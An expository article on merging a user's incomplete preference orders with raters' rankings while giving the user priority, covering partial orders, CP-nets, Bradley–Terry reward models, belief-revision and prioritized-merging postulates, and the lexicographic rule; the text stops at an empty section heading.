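# Merging incomplete preference orders with priority to one user, and its use in reward modelling

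## Partial orders, conditional preferences and reward models

Merging incomplete preference orders with priority to one user means combining that user's stated preferences with other people's rankings of the same options, and following the user's preferences wherever the two conflict. The problem belongs to preference theory, which economists, philosophers and computer scientists all study. It comes up whenever software acts for someone with only partial information about what that person wants, as recommender systems, automated negotiators and personalised language models do.

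Suppose that an assistant can answer a question briefly (a), step by step (b), with references (c) or in a chatty tone (d), and needs to rank all four. The user has said only that they prefer brief answers to step-by-step ones. Other people, the raters, have compared all four kinds, and their pooled ranking from best to worst is b, c, a, d. Copying the raters' ranking would put b above a, which contradicts the user. The user's preference and the raters' ranking are each consistent, but keeping a above b and taking the other five pairs from the raters creates a cycle. The result puts a above b, b above c and c above a, so none of the three is best.

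Users leave some preferences unstated. Henckens, Mohajeri Parizi and Sileno (2021) point out in *Enriching a CP-Net by Asymmetric Merging* that defining preferences over every variable can be tedious or impossible, and that the number of variables keeps growing. Data on each user are also limited. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that users in PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with language models, have 5.7 conversations each on average.

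### Orders, closure and cycles

Let x > y mean that x is strictly better than y. In *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, Haret and Wallner (2021) represent stated preferences as a strict partial order, which is a transitive and irreflexive relation. Transitive means that if x > y and y > z, then x > z. Irreflexive means that no item is better than itself. Together these properties rule out having both x > y and y > x, since transitivity would then give x > x. A strict partial order need not rank every pair. One that does is called a linear order, which is a list from best to worst.

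A weak order lies between the two. It sorts items into levels. Every item on a higher level is better than every item on a lower one, and items on the same level are unranked against each other. Equivalently, a weak order is a strict partial order in which being unranked is transitive, that is, if x is unranked against y, and y against z, then x is unranked against z. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, define a weak order through the relation "at least as good as", which must be transitive and hold in at least one direction for every pair. The definitions are equivalent if "x is at least as good as y" means "y is not strictly better than x".

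Listing the cases shows that 13 of the 19 strict partial orders on three items a, b and c are also weak orders: one with no comparisons, three with one item above the other two, three with two items above the remaining one, and six full rankings. The other six each have a single comparison, such as a > b with c unranked against both, as when a user has stated only one preference among three options.

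The transitive closure of a set of comparisons is that set plus every comparison that follows from it by chaining. The closure of a > b, b > c and c > d orders all six pairs of the four items, so it is a linear order. The closure of a > b and c > d adds no comparisons and leaves four of the six pairs unordered. A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point. A set of comparisons contains a cycle exactly when its closure ranks some item above itself.

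Combining two transitive orders can produce a relation that is not transitive. In Haret and Wallner's opening example, an initial order ranks 1 above 2 above 3, and new information with priority ranks 3 above 1. Adding the new comparison to the old ones produces a cycle, so part of the initial order must be dropped. One can keep 1 above 2, keep 2 above 3, or drop both. The assistant's repaired ranking also contains a cycle, so its transitive closure on a, b and c contains every comparison in both directions, including both a > b and b > a. Preservation therefore requires that every strict preference the user stated holds in the merged order and that its reverse does not.

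Philosophers have argued over whether cyclic preferences are irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reviews the best-known argument that they are, in which a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each exchange she likes. A dealer can swap A for C, C for B and B for A, after which she holds the stamp she started with and is thirty cents poorer. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a preferred stamp, whatever trades came before, and critics can reject that assumption. For merging, it is enough to object that an order a > b > c > a gives no help in choosing among a, b and c, which is what the assistant wanted a ranking for.

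### Three kinds of silence

A user may not have ranked one option above another for at least three reasons: nobody has asked, the user has judged the options equally good (a tie), or the user has declined to compare them. *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation* (Pini, Rossi and colleagues, 2010) gives each case its own symbol. Its examples of options a user might decline to compare are a biography and a novel, which people judge by different criteria, and a fast, expensive laptop and a slow, cheap one. If nobody has asked about a pair, the answer could be a preference in either direction, a tie or a refusal to compare.

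Terminology varies between authors. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (2017), for instance, uses "incomparability" for a lack of information, which Pini and colleagues call "incompleteness". It also treats a tie as information that constrains the result more than an unranked pair does. Below, a "gap" is any pair that the user has neither ranked nor judged equal, whether because they refused or because the question never came up.

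In practice, each kind of missing preference implies something different about other pairs. Suppose the user has ranked a above b and has said nothing yet about a and c.

| The user's position on b and c | What can still hold between a and c |
|---|---|
| Not yet asked | a better, c better, a tie, or a refusal |
| Tie | a better |
| Refusal | a better, or a refusal |

The bottom row comes from a worked example by Pini and colleagues. If c were better than a, it would also be better than b, because a is better than b, but the user has declined to rank b and c. A tie between a and c would have the same effect. The other two rows are derived from the usual rules. Whatever beats b also beats anything tied with b, but if the user was never asked to compare b and c, knowing that a beats b tells us nothing about how a compares with c.

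Raters' comparisons are therefore evidence about something unknown when the user was never asked about a pair, but they would overrule the user's own judgement when the user declared a tie. Refusals are harder to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of incompleteness that help here. Some incompleteness is resolvable in exactly one way, because the person has a complete preference that more reflection would reveal. Some is resolvable in several ways, and nothing yet determines which. Some is irresolvable: a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If the user has a hidden preference, a rater's answer is a guess that can be right or wrong. Otherwise, it attributes to the user a preference that the user does not have, though it may still be useful for reaching a decision.

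Economists can complete a preference order without raters. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* (2023) recognises that an order may be incomplete because the person is undecided or because the modeller lacks data. It then looks for the complete relation closest to the incomplete one, measuring distance by the choices that each relation implies. The method treats both causes alike, which is reasonable for summarising what someone has said, but less so if new evidence could still fill in pairs the person was never asked about.

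Cailloux and Destercke draw on experiments in psychology to argue that refusals are real, and not only noise in the way people answer. In one experiment, subjects considered two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up at $750,000 a year and a partial one at $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly between them, 48% took the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead named the cost at which they would find the programmes equally good, and only 12% gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. Random errors would not shift the result so far in one direction. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that many people have no settled preference over such pairs. This conclusion depends on their definition of a preference as an attraction that survives irrelevant changes in how the question is put, and they accept that a researcher who studies only direct choices may reasonably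 assume completeness. The experiment also compared different groups, so it cannot show which individuals lacked a preference.

Whatever the cause of the missing comparisons, the relation of being unranked need not be transitive. Suppose a user ranks a above b and never mentions c, so that c is unranked against both. Software that stores each missing comparison as a tie will record that a ties with c and c ties with b, which together imply that a ties with b. It must then either drop the user's one stated preference or hold an inconsistent record.

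Even sincere judgements of equality can be intransitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each seems as good as the next, but someone who dislikes sugar clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Weak orders rule this pattern out by definition, so they idealise ties, and they represent gaps in preferences even less well.

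### Conditional preferences

Options often consist of several features, and an outcome is a complete option with a value for every feature. Ranking outcomes one at a time soon becomes impractical, since ten features with two values each already make 1,024 outcomes. People also tend to state preferences about features conditionally, preferring one wine with fish and another with meat. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, designed conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, to record such statements compactly. For each feature, the user names its parents, which are the other features that affect the preference over its values. The user then fills in a table for that feature, with one row ranking its values for each combination of parent values.

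Their smallest example is a dinner with two features, soup and wine:

| Feature | Condition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | none | fish > vegetable |
| Wine | fish soup | white > red |
| Wine | vegetable soup | red > white |

The dependency graph has an arrow from each parent to the feature that depends on it. In this example, the only arrow goes from soup to wine.

Each row states a preference that holds when all else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room. He meant that a round table would be better than a square one similar in height, wood, price and so on, not that any round table would be better than any square one. Formally, let u be a combination of values for the parents of a feature X, and let y be a combination of values for all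 the remaining features. If the row for u ranks x above x′, then the outcome (u, x, y) is better than (u, x′, y) for every y. The row does not directly rank outcomes that differ in any feature other than X.

Changing one feature to a value that the relevant row prefers is an improving flip. The dinner network allows four:

- vegetable soup with white wine → vegetable soup with red wine (wine table)
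- vegetable soup with red wine → fish soup with red wine (soup table)
- fish soup with red wine → fish soup with white wine (wine table)
- vegetable soup with white wine → fish soup with white wine (soup table)

One outcome is better than another if a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. The order on outcomes is thus the transitive closure of the single flips (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, *Pareto and Majority Voting in mCP-nets*). In the dinner example, the chain ranks all four outcomes, from best to worst: fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, vegetable with white. Fish soup with the wrong wine ranks above vegetable soup with the right one, although nobody stated that the soup matters more than the wine. Boutilier and colleagues describe this as a somewhat surprising effect of the all-else-equal reading, which gives a parent's preferences priority over those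 of its children.

Boutilier and colleagues also proved that if a chain of improving flips leads from one outcome to another, every ranking consistent with the tables puts the second outcome higher. If no such chain exists and the dependency graph has no cycle, they proved that at least one consistent ranking does not put the second outcome higher. They also proved that a network with complete tables and no cycle in its dependency graph has at least one consistent ranking. Setting each feature to its preferred value, parents before children, quickly finds the best outcome in such a network. Comparing two arbitrary outcomes is computationally hard in general, because the chain between them may be long and indirect.

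Even when the user has filled in every table, some outcomes can remain unranked relative to each other. Suppose the user prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and white wine to red whatever the soup. Fish soup with white wine is then best and vegetable soup with red wine is worst, but no chain of flips connects fish with red to vegetable with white. Each is better on one feature, and the tables do not specify how to trade one feature against the other.

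An incomplete table, which lacks a row or has a row that leaves some values of the feature unranked, adds another kind of gap. Boutilier and colleagues distinguish this from a tie, where two values are equally good under some condition. A tie allows flips between the values in both directions, while a row that leaves them unranked allows neither flip. They observe that when the wine row for fish soup is missing or holds a tie, the dinner has two unbeaten outcomes, fish soup with either wine.

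The two cases differ below the top-ranked dinners. With a tie, fish soup with white wine is as good as fish soup with red, which beats vegetable soup with red, so fish with white also beats vegetable with red. With the row missing, this last comparison cannot be derived, because the only improving flip from vegetable soup with red wine leads to fish soup with red wine, which has no improving flips. The missing row therefore leaves fish soup with white wine incomparable with both fish soup with red and vegetable soup with red, the second of which differs from it in both soup and wine. The rules for flips also treat a row that the user declined to fill the same as one that nobody asked about.

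Haret, Novaro and Grandi (2018), in *Preference Aggregation with Incomplete CP-nets*, treat incomplete tables as the normal case. They argue that complete tables are often a burden to supply, and that users should be free to be as precise as they like and to add detail later. Their generalised CP-nets are sets of conditional statements, each of which may mention only some of the other features. As a result, a dependency graph without cycles no longer guarantees consistency. In their example, a user ranks three values of a feature D, preferring d1 to d2 if a holds, d2 to d3 if b holds, and d3 to d1 if c holds. The dependency graph has no cycle, because all its arrows point to D, but the preferences over D form a cycle when a, b and c hold together. A standard table would have had a separate row for that combination, and the user would have had to resolve the conflict to order the three values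 in it.

A cycle in the dependency graph means that features affect one another's preferences in a loop, whereas a cycle among outcomes means that some outcome is better than itself. The example with D shows that outcomes can form a cycle even when the dependency graph has none. A cycle in the dependency graph can also be harmless. If the soup should match the wine and the wine should match the soup, both matching dinners are stable and a consistent ranking exists. But if the soup should match the wine while the wine should contrast with the soup, improving flips cycle endlessly through all four dinners.

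The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes CP-nets as balancing expressive power and computational efficiency. They also suit gap-filling because a missing row is easy to find. Henckens and colleagues fill gaps in a user's CP-net with an algorithm that copies preferences from a reference network.

### Reward models

Developers of language models usually represent preferences with numbers instead. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. Developers use these scores either to train a language model to produce high-scoring responses or to pick the best of several responses it has generated. They train the reward model on comparisons in which a person chooses between two responses to the same prompt.

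The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x, and write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. In the form that Lee and colleagues give, the probability that a person prefers y⁺ to y⁻ is

P(y⁺ > y⁻ | x) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probabilities depend only on these differences, so adding the same amount to every score for a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

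Training looks for the score function that makes the recorded choices most probable. It minimises the loss

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))],

where E stands for the average over all comparisons in the data. When the chosen response leads by two points, a comparison contributes about 0.13 to the loss; when the scores are equal, 0.69; when the chosen response trails by two points, 2.13. Each training step adjusts the model so as to widen the lead of chosen responses over rejected ones, and the push from a comparison is proportional to 1 − σ(lead), the probability that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. Comparisons that the model already predicts well barely move it. The scores come from a neural network that reads the text, so the trained model also scores responses that no person has ever compared.

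Each record in this format contains a chosen response and a rejected one, with no way to indicate that a user finds two responses equally good, cannot compare them or was not asked about them. The distinction cannot be recovered from the scores afterwards either. In an illustration by Lee and colleagues, one user prefers a formal response to a casual one, another user prefers the reverse, and a model trained on both preferences gives the responses roughly equal scores. Two responses that everybody finds equally good would also get roughly equal scores.

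A score also ranks or ties every pair of responses to a prompt, since two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. The resulting order is therefore always a weak order. Cailloux and Destercke point out, for models of value in general, that no single real-valued function can represent incomplete preferences. For the user who has ranked a above b and left c open, any scores with r(a) > r(b) must put c below a, above b, or both, because a number that is not below r(a) is above r(b). The scores therefore add at least one strict preference that the user did not give, and c can tie with at most one of a and b.

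A developer could ignore small differences in score, which reproduces some partial orders but not all. With scores of 2 for a, 1 for c and 0 for b, and a rule that ignores differences below 1.5, a beats b and c stays unranked against both, as the user intended. But suppose a user has ranked a above b and c above d and left the other four pairs open, and let t be the smallest difference that counts. The leads of a over b and c over d are each at least t, so they add up to at least 2t. The leads of a over d and c over b have the same total, so at least one of them must also be at least t, and the rule ranks a pair that the user left open. (This too is a derivation.) A small difference is also a poor way to represent a pair the user left open, because two responses can score about the same even when the user has compared them carefully.

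A reward model would avoid the difficulty if it used several scores and ranked one response above another only when all the scores agreed. If one score orders the items c, a, b and another orders them a, b, c, they agree that a ranks above b but disagree about how c compares with either. Standard reward models, however, return only one score for each response. The models that Lee and colleagues describe use separate weights for each user, but they still give each user a single score per response, which settles even the comparisons that the user left open.

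## What it means to give one person's preferences priority

A developer who promises to put the user first could be promising several things. In the assistant example, the user has stated a > b and the raters rank the answers b, c, a, d. The table lists four guarantees, each of which includes those above it.

| Guarantee | What it requires | A result that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The user's statements stay in the record | Software overwrites a > b with the raters' b > a |
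| Inclusion | Each comparison the user stated holds in the merged ranking | Software stores a > b but ranks the answers b, c, a, d |
| Preservation | The reverse of a stated comparison never holds as well | The merged relation contains a > b, b > c and c > a |
| Respect for refusals | Options the user refused to compare stay unranked | The user refused to compare b and c, and the merged ranking is a, b, c, d |

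A record alone guarantees little, since the ranking can ignore it, but it matters when the user changes their mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) makes a similar point about beliefs. A belief base contains the sentences someone holds independently, while a belief set also contains everything that follows from them. In its example, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their belief sets agree on both matters. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

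Preferences behave in the same way. Suppose one user has stated a > b and b > c, and another has stated those two and also a > c. Both sets of preferences have the same transitive closure. If both users withdraw b > c, the first no longer has any basis for a > c, but the second still does because they stated it directly. Storing only the merged ranking loses this difference between the users, as well as the record of which comparisons came from raters.

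Some ways of representing merged opinions satisfy inclusion but are designed to violate preservation. In *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs*, Maynard-Reid and Lehmann let a relation contain both a > b and b > a, to record that there are reasons on both sides. This distinguishes a group that is divided over two films from one that is indifferent between them. If a passer-by recommends one of the films, the indifferent group may as well choose it, but the divided group should hesitate.

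When a more reliable source has no opinion, Maynard-Reid and Lehmann let less reliable sources supply one. They accept that this is sometimes a bad idea, but think it is often better to adopt the less reliable opinion as a default until better information arrives. This policy suits pairs the user hasn't been asked about better than pairs the user has refused to compare, because the user has already answered by refusing.

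Respecting a refusal also restricts which other comparisons can be added. If the user has refused to rank b against c, adding b > d from one rater and d > c from another would rank b above c by transitivity, although neither rater compared the two. If the user has stated a > b but refused to compare c with either, the merged order cannot be a weak order, because in a weak order two options that are both unranked against c are also unranked against each other.

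### A lemma on preservation

Checking preservation directly would mean looking for the reverse of every stated comparison in the transitive closure. The following lemma, which is a derivation and not a result from the literature, gives a simpler test: *if the merged relation contains every comparison the user stated and has no cycle, then neither it nor its transitive closure reverses any of them.*

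To prove the lemma, suppose that the user stated x > y and that the closure contains y > x. Then the merged relation contains a chain of comparisons from y down to x. It also contains x > y, because it contains everything the user stated. Together, these comparisons form a cycle, which contradicts the lemma's assumption that the merged relation has no cycles.

The lemma also protects preferences implied by the user's statements. If the user stated a > b and b > c, adding c > a would create a cycle.

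Neither condition is enough alone, since the raters' ranking has no cycle but reverses a > b, and the assistant's repaired ranking includes a > b but has a cycle. The absence of cycles is not strictly necessary, because a cycle among three options the user never mentioned need not reverse any of the user's preferences. However, a ranking with such a cycle is not a strict partial order.

If the user's own statements contain a cycle, no merged order can include them all. Otherwise, a developer can always preserve them by keeping the user's comparisons and adding nothing. The difficulty is in adding as many comparisons as possible without creating a cycle. A finite list of options is easy to check for cycles by repeatedly removing an option that no remaining option beats. If every option left is beaten by another, the remaining options contain a cycle.

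### Priority for new information

Logicians have studied priority mostly for beliefs. The standard theory is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. It represents a person's beliefs as a logically closed set K. Revising K by a sentence p produces a new set, K ∗ p, which drops only as much of K as consistency with p requires. Under the *success* postulate, K ∗ p always contains p, so new information always takes priority over old beliefs. A separate postulate requires K ∗ p to be consistent whenever p is.

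Konieczny, in *Dynamics of Beliefs*, explains that new information should take priority over a person's old beliefs because the theory assumes it is more reliable. He adds two principles, that the result should be coherent and that it should change the old beliefs as little as possible.

For preferences, the user's statements are the new information and the raters' comparisons are the old beliefs. Success then corresponds to inclusion, and success together with consistency corresponds to preservation. Success alone is too weak for the same reason that inclusion is. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent belief set contains p, but it also contains "not p" and every other sentence. Similarly, the closure of a cycle ranks each option in the cycle above all the others in it. Haret and Wallner develop a version of AGM revision that applies directly to preference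 orders.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the six basic postulates for revision, since a person may find some statements too implausible to ever accept. One alternative is Makinson's screened revision, which marks certain beliefs as a core. It rejects any input that contradicts the core and keeps every core belief when it accepts other inputs. This suggests that a user could also be given priority by treating their statements as the core and the raters' comparisons as inputs.

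Under either arrangement, priority need not depend on who spoke last. In *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*, Delgrande, Dubois and Lang (2006) object to favouring the latest input in theories of repeated revision. If three friends leave messages about a party you missed, the order of the messages doesn't help you decide which friend to believe. Historians may even trust an older report more, because its writer lived closer to the event. Delgrande and colleagues conclude that, when the world is not changing, the reliability of each source should be specified explicitly, not inferred from the order of arrival. A user may state preferences before or after the raters do, so gap-filling also needs to keep priority separate from order of arrival.

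### Merging several sources

AGM revision deals with one body of old beliefs, but raters can disagree with one another. Belief merging combines several belief bases into one. Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed nine postulates for merging under integrity constraints. These constraints are conditions the result must obey, such as physical laws. Under these postulates, the result must imply the constraints and must be consistent if the constraints are. If the bases and the constraints are all consistent together, the result is their conjunction.

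Another of the nine postulates is fairness, which requires that if two bases both satisfy the constraints, the result of merging them is compatible with both or with neither. A user who enters the merger as an ordinary source can therefore lose inclusion. Suppose the user holds p, a single rater holds "not p", and there are no constraints. Any consistent result is compatible with at least one of the two, so fairness makes it compatible with both, and it does not imply p. Voting rules for CP-nets that count every agent equally are unsuitable for the same reason.

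A developer can avoid this by making the user's statements the constraint and merging only the raters' bases. The raters then count equally with one another, and the user's statements hold regardless of what the raters say. Konieczny notes that when there is only one base to merge, this procedure is AGM revision.

Delgrande and colleagues allow any number of priority levels. In *prioritized merging*, each statement has a level, several statements can share one, and higher levels take precedence over lower ones. (The phrase "priority-based merging" also names an operator, Pr-Merge, that ranks outcomes, not agents.) They propose five basic postulates:

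| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prioritized monotonicity | Adding a lower level never removes a conclusion drawn from the levels above it |
| Consistency | The result is consistent |
| Optimism | If all the statements are consistent together, the result is their conjunction |
| Tautology | Adding a logical truth as a new top level changes nothing |
| Irrelevance of syntax | Replacing statements with logically equivalent ones changes nothing |

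Monotonicity and optimism together imply a property called generalized success, which says that if the statements on the top few levels are consistent together, the merged result implies all of them. Optimism ensures that merging those levels alone gives their conjunction, and monotonicity ensures that adding the lower levels removes nothing from it.

Preservation follows from generalized success if the rules for strict partial orders are on the top level, the user's comparisons on the next and the raters' comparisons at the bottom. If the user's comparisons have no cycle, the top two levels are consistent together, so the result implies every comparison the user made. Because the result is also consistent and obeys the rules for orders, it cannot imply the reverse of any of those comparisons. A refusal can have the same protection if the developer records it on the user's level as a statement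 such as "neither b > c nor c > b".

Two further postulates concern how the merger proceeds. *Right associativity* allows one to merge the upper levels first, treat the result as a single top-priority statement, and then bring in the next level down. The other, which Delgrande and colleagues label (Add), requires that if a new statement is consistent with the merged result, adding it to the highest level only adds it to the result. A user who confirms a comparison that the merger had already filled in would therefore change nothing else. With one statement on each of two levels, the basic postulates and (Add) yield the AGM postulates for revision.

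### What priority leaves open

These postulates protect the user but do not always determine which of the raters' statements to add. Let p be "the café is open" and q be "the lights are on". The user holds p. One rater holds "not p or q", meaning that if the café is open then the lights are on, and another holds "not q". Each rater's statement is consistent with p, and adding the first would imply q while adding the second would imply "not q". The two statements cannot both be added to p, because together they imply that the café is closed.

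If p, "not p or q" and "not q" had equal priority, one could keep any two of them. The last two together imply "not p", so p could be rejected. Giving p priority rules out that pair and leaves p with "not p or q", or p with "not q". The user's statement gives no reason to choose one over the other.

Delgrande and colleagues review several operators that handle such conflicts differently. *Best-out* works down from the top and stops at the first level that conflicts with those above, dropping that level and everything below it. *Discrimin* keeps, at each level, a set of statements to which no more can be added consistently. If several such sets exist, it accepts only what follows from every one of them. *Leximin* does the same but considers only the sets with the most statements, counting repetitions. Running them on the café example, and on two variations of it, gives these results:

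| Operator | Raters hold "not p or q" and "not q" | A rater adds an unrelated r | A third rater also holds "not q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-out | p | p | p |
| Discrimin | p | p and r | p |
| Leximin | p | p and r | p and not q |

Every result implies p. Best-out discards r, which nobody disputes, because r is on the same level as the conflicting statements. Leximin decides q by majority among the raters. A fourth operator, linear merging, requires a strict ranking of the statements. It goes down the ranking and accepts each statement that is consistent with those already accepted. It gives "p and q" if "not p or q" ranks above "not q", and "p and not q" otherwise, so it settles the dispute over q only because someone has already ranked the raters.

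Konieczny writes in *Propositional Belief Merging and Belief Negotiation Model* that when some sources are known to be more reliable, it is enough to make the less reliable ones give way first, but how to merge equally reliable sources remains the more fundamental problem. Delgrande and colleagues prove that every operator satisfying the five basic postulates and right associativity works level by level, merging the statements on each level as equals, with the result from the levels above as a constraint. With such an operator, once the user is placed above the raters, the only remaining choice is how to merge the raters' statements under the constraint from the user's level. Discrimin and leximin work this way, but best-out does not. If the levels from top to bottom are t, "not t" and s, best-out returns only t, while merging the top two levels first and then adding s gives "t and s".

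The assistant's ranking raises the same issue, since the user's a > b is compatible with either the raters' b > c or their c > a, but not with both. If the raters' ranking enters as six separate comparisons, discrimin finds two acceptable orders: a, b, c, d and c, a, b, d. Both put a above b and d last, but they place c differently, so the merged order leaves c unranked against a and b. Best-out drops all six comparisons and returns only a > b.

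The result also depends on how the developer divides the raters' data into statements. If the whole ranking b, c, a, d is one statement, discrimin must accept or reject all of it, so it too returns only a > b. Delgrande and colleagues give an example in which one source makes two claims and a more reliable source denies the second. Discrimin keeps the first claim if the two are separate statements, but drops both if they form one conjunction.

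Priority could also be weaker than this. Delgrande and colleagues consider a rule under which enough repetitions of a lower-level statement override a higher-level one, and note that it violates prioritized monotonicity. Weighting the user's comparisons works similarly. If one comparison by the user counts as much as 50 by raters and the heavier side wins, 51 raters can reverse it. A large weight makes a reversal less likely, but it does not guarantee that the merged order includes the user's preferences.

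### Do the same rules suit preferences?

All of this theory began with statements about one shared world. If the user thinks the café is open and a rater thinks it is closed, one of them is wrong, and giving priority to the more reliable source makes an error less likely. But if the user prefers brief answers and a rater prefers step-by-step ones, neither has to be mistaken, so the usual argument for priority, that one source is more likely to be right, does not seem to apply.

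*The Epistemic View of Belief Merging* distinguishes two purposes of merging. On the synthesis view, merging aims to represent what the sources hold as well as possible. On the epistemic view, it aims to get as close as possible to the true state of the world. The epistemic view applies only to beliefs, because there is no "true goal" for merging to find. Researchers have still recommended the same merging postulates for beliefs and goals, reasoning that both kinds of merging synthesise what the sources supply.

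How well a majority of raters predicts a user's preference depends on how likely each rater is to share it. Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers and independent voters who each have the same chance, above one half, of being right. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. For a preference, the nearest thing to a right answer is what the user would say if asked, provided the user has a settled preference. Suppose that 101 raters each independently have a 60% chance of sharing the user's preference. The majority will then match the user about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, because the user's taste is unusual, the majority will match only about 2% of the time, and adding more raters will lower that percentage further.

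Giving one source priority requires only a single result and a rule about whose statements prevail in it, not a shared truth that all the sources describe. The assistant has to produce one ranking for the user, so the user's comparisons should prevail, without any claim that the user judges answers more accurately than the raters do. Konieczny notes that priorities can express hierarchical importance as well as reliability. Delgrande and colleagues suggest that their basic postulates also suit the merging of goals that differ in importance.

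The history of the AGM model gives the reply some support. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the model grew partly out of attempts to formalise changes in legal norms, and one can choose which of two conflicting norms to set aside without asking which is true. But researchers who later applied the model to norms had to modify it extensively, and applying it to preferences seems to require some changes too.

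Inclusion makes the user what social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences, calls a dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences always become the group's. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining complete rankings, with ties allowed, can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, one of which is that nobody is a dictator. Having a dictator would be a serious fault in an election, where the result binds everyone, but not here, because the assistant's ranking is for one person. Arrow's theorem is still a problem when merging the raters' preferences. Maynard-Reid and Lehmann point out that an earlier method for merging sources of different reliability is subject to the theorem when some sources are equally reliable, and this is one reason they represent conflict separately from indifference.

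Optimism is the postulate that transfers least well from beliefs to preferences. An undisputed report of a fact is normally a reason to believe it. If a rater prefers c to d and the user has said nothing about either, optimism requires the merger to adopt the rater's preference, because it is consistent with everything the user said. Whether that preference tells us anything about the user depends on how similar their tastes are, which consistency cannot establish. Optimism can also conflict with respect for refusals. Suppose the user has stated a > b and refused to compare b with c, but the software has stored only a > b. A rater's b > c is consistent with a > b, so the merged order must include it. If the software also records the refusal as a statement, b > c is inconsistent with what the user said, and the merger must leave it out.

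## Letting the user's order decide first and the raters' order second

The lexicographic rule and prioritized composition both give the user's order priority over the raters'. They are easy to confuse, because they differ only on pairs that the user has left open:

| The user's position on x and y | Lexicographic rule | Prioritized composition |
|---|---|---|
| x better | x better | x better |
| Tie | The raters' preference | The raters' preference |
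| Gap | Unranked | The raters' preference |

The names of these rules also vary. Spyratos and Meghini's *Combining Preference Relations* compares restricted and unrestricted versions of prioritization, which correspond to the lexicographic rule and prioritized composition. Christoff, Gratzl and Roy's *Priority Merge and Intersection Modalities* (2021) studies the logic of the lexicographic rule under the name "priority merge".

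### The lexicographic rule

The lexicographic rule compares two options by the user's order first and uses the raters' order only if the user ranks them equally, just as a dictionary uses second letters only for words whose first letters match. In *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations*, Andréka, Ryan and Schobbens (2002) studied a general form of this rule that combines any family of orders according to a priority among them.

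The rule applies to preorders, which are transitive relations in which every item is at least as good as itself. Let x ≥ᵢ y mean that source i considers x at least as good as y, and let x >ᵢ y mean that x ≥ᵢ y holds but y ≥ᵢ x does not. In a tie both x ≥ᵢ y and y ≥ᵢ x hold, and in a gap neither does, so a preorder keeps the two apart. In the notation of Velázquez-Quesada (2017), in *Reliability-Based Preference Dynamics*, the merged order has x ≥ y if and only if

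for every source i, either x ≥ᵢ y, or some source j with higher priority than i has x >ⱼ y.

With the user (u) above a single reference order from the raters (r), this reduces to

x ≥ y if and only if (x ≥ᵤ y and x ≥ᵣ y) or x >ᵤ y.

In one of Velázquez-Quesada's examples, friends are choosing among three films. The friend with the highest priority likes films 1 and 3 equally and film 2 least. The next friend prefers film 3 to film 1, so the merged ranking is 3, 1, 2. The third friend's preferences make no difference because no ties remain. Velázquez-Quesada proves that whenever the priorities rank all the sources from first to last, the rule amounts to breaking ties in this way.

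Under the two-source formula, if the user's order doesn't compare x and y, the merged order doesn't either, whatever the raters prefer. When neither x ≥ᵤ y nor y ≥ᵤ x holds, x >ᵤ y fails too, so neither half of the formula can give x ≥ y. The same reasoning rules out y ≥ x.

A user who has declared no ties therefore gets their own order back unchanged. In the assistant example, the rule returns only a > b, even though the raters ranked all four kinds of answer. Spyratos and Meghini criticise the rule for dropping harmless comparisons. In their example, the source with the highest priority prefers item 2 to item 3, the next prefers 1 to 2, and the last prefers 3 to 2. The rule returns only 2 above 3, although adding 1 above 2 would not create a cycle.

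The rule never reverses the user's strict preferences. If x >ᵤ y, then x ≥ y holds in the merged order, and y ≥ x fails because either half of the formula would require y ≥ᵤ x. The merged order is also transitive. Suppose that x ≥ y and y ≥ z. Either half of the formula implies that x ≥ᵤ y and y ≥ᵤ z. If at least one of these is strict, then x >ᵤ z, so x ≥ z. If both are ties, the merged comparisons must have come from the first half of the formula, so x ≥ᵣ y and y ≥ᵣ z. Then x ≥ᵤ z and x ≥ᵣ z, which again gives x ≥ z. Spyratos and Meghini add that the rule never creates a cycle from relations that have none, even if those relations are not transitive.

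Suppose the raters enter as separate sources with no priority among them. Where the user has a tie between x and y, the general formula then gives x ≥ y only if every rater considers x at least as good as y. A single dissenter among 100 raters can therefore leave the pair unranked. A developer who wants the majority to break ties has to pool the raters into one reference order first.

### Why the rule is unique

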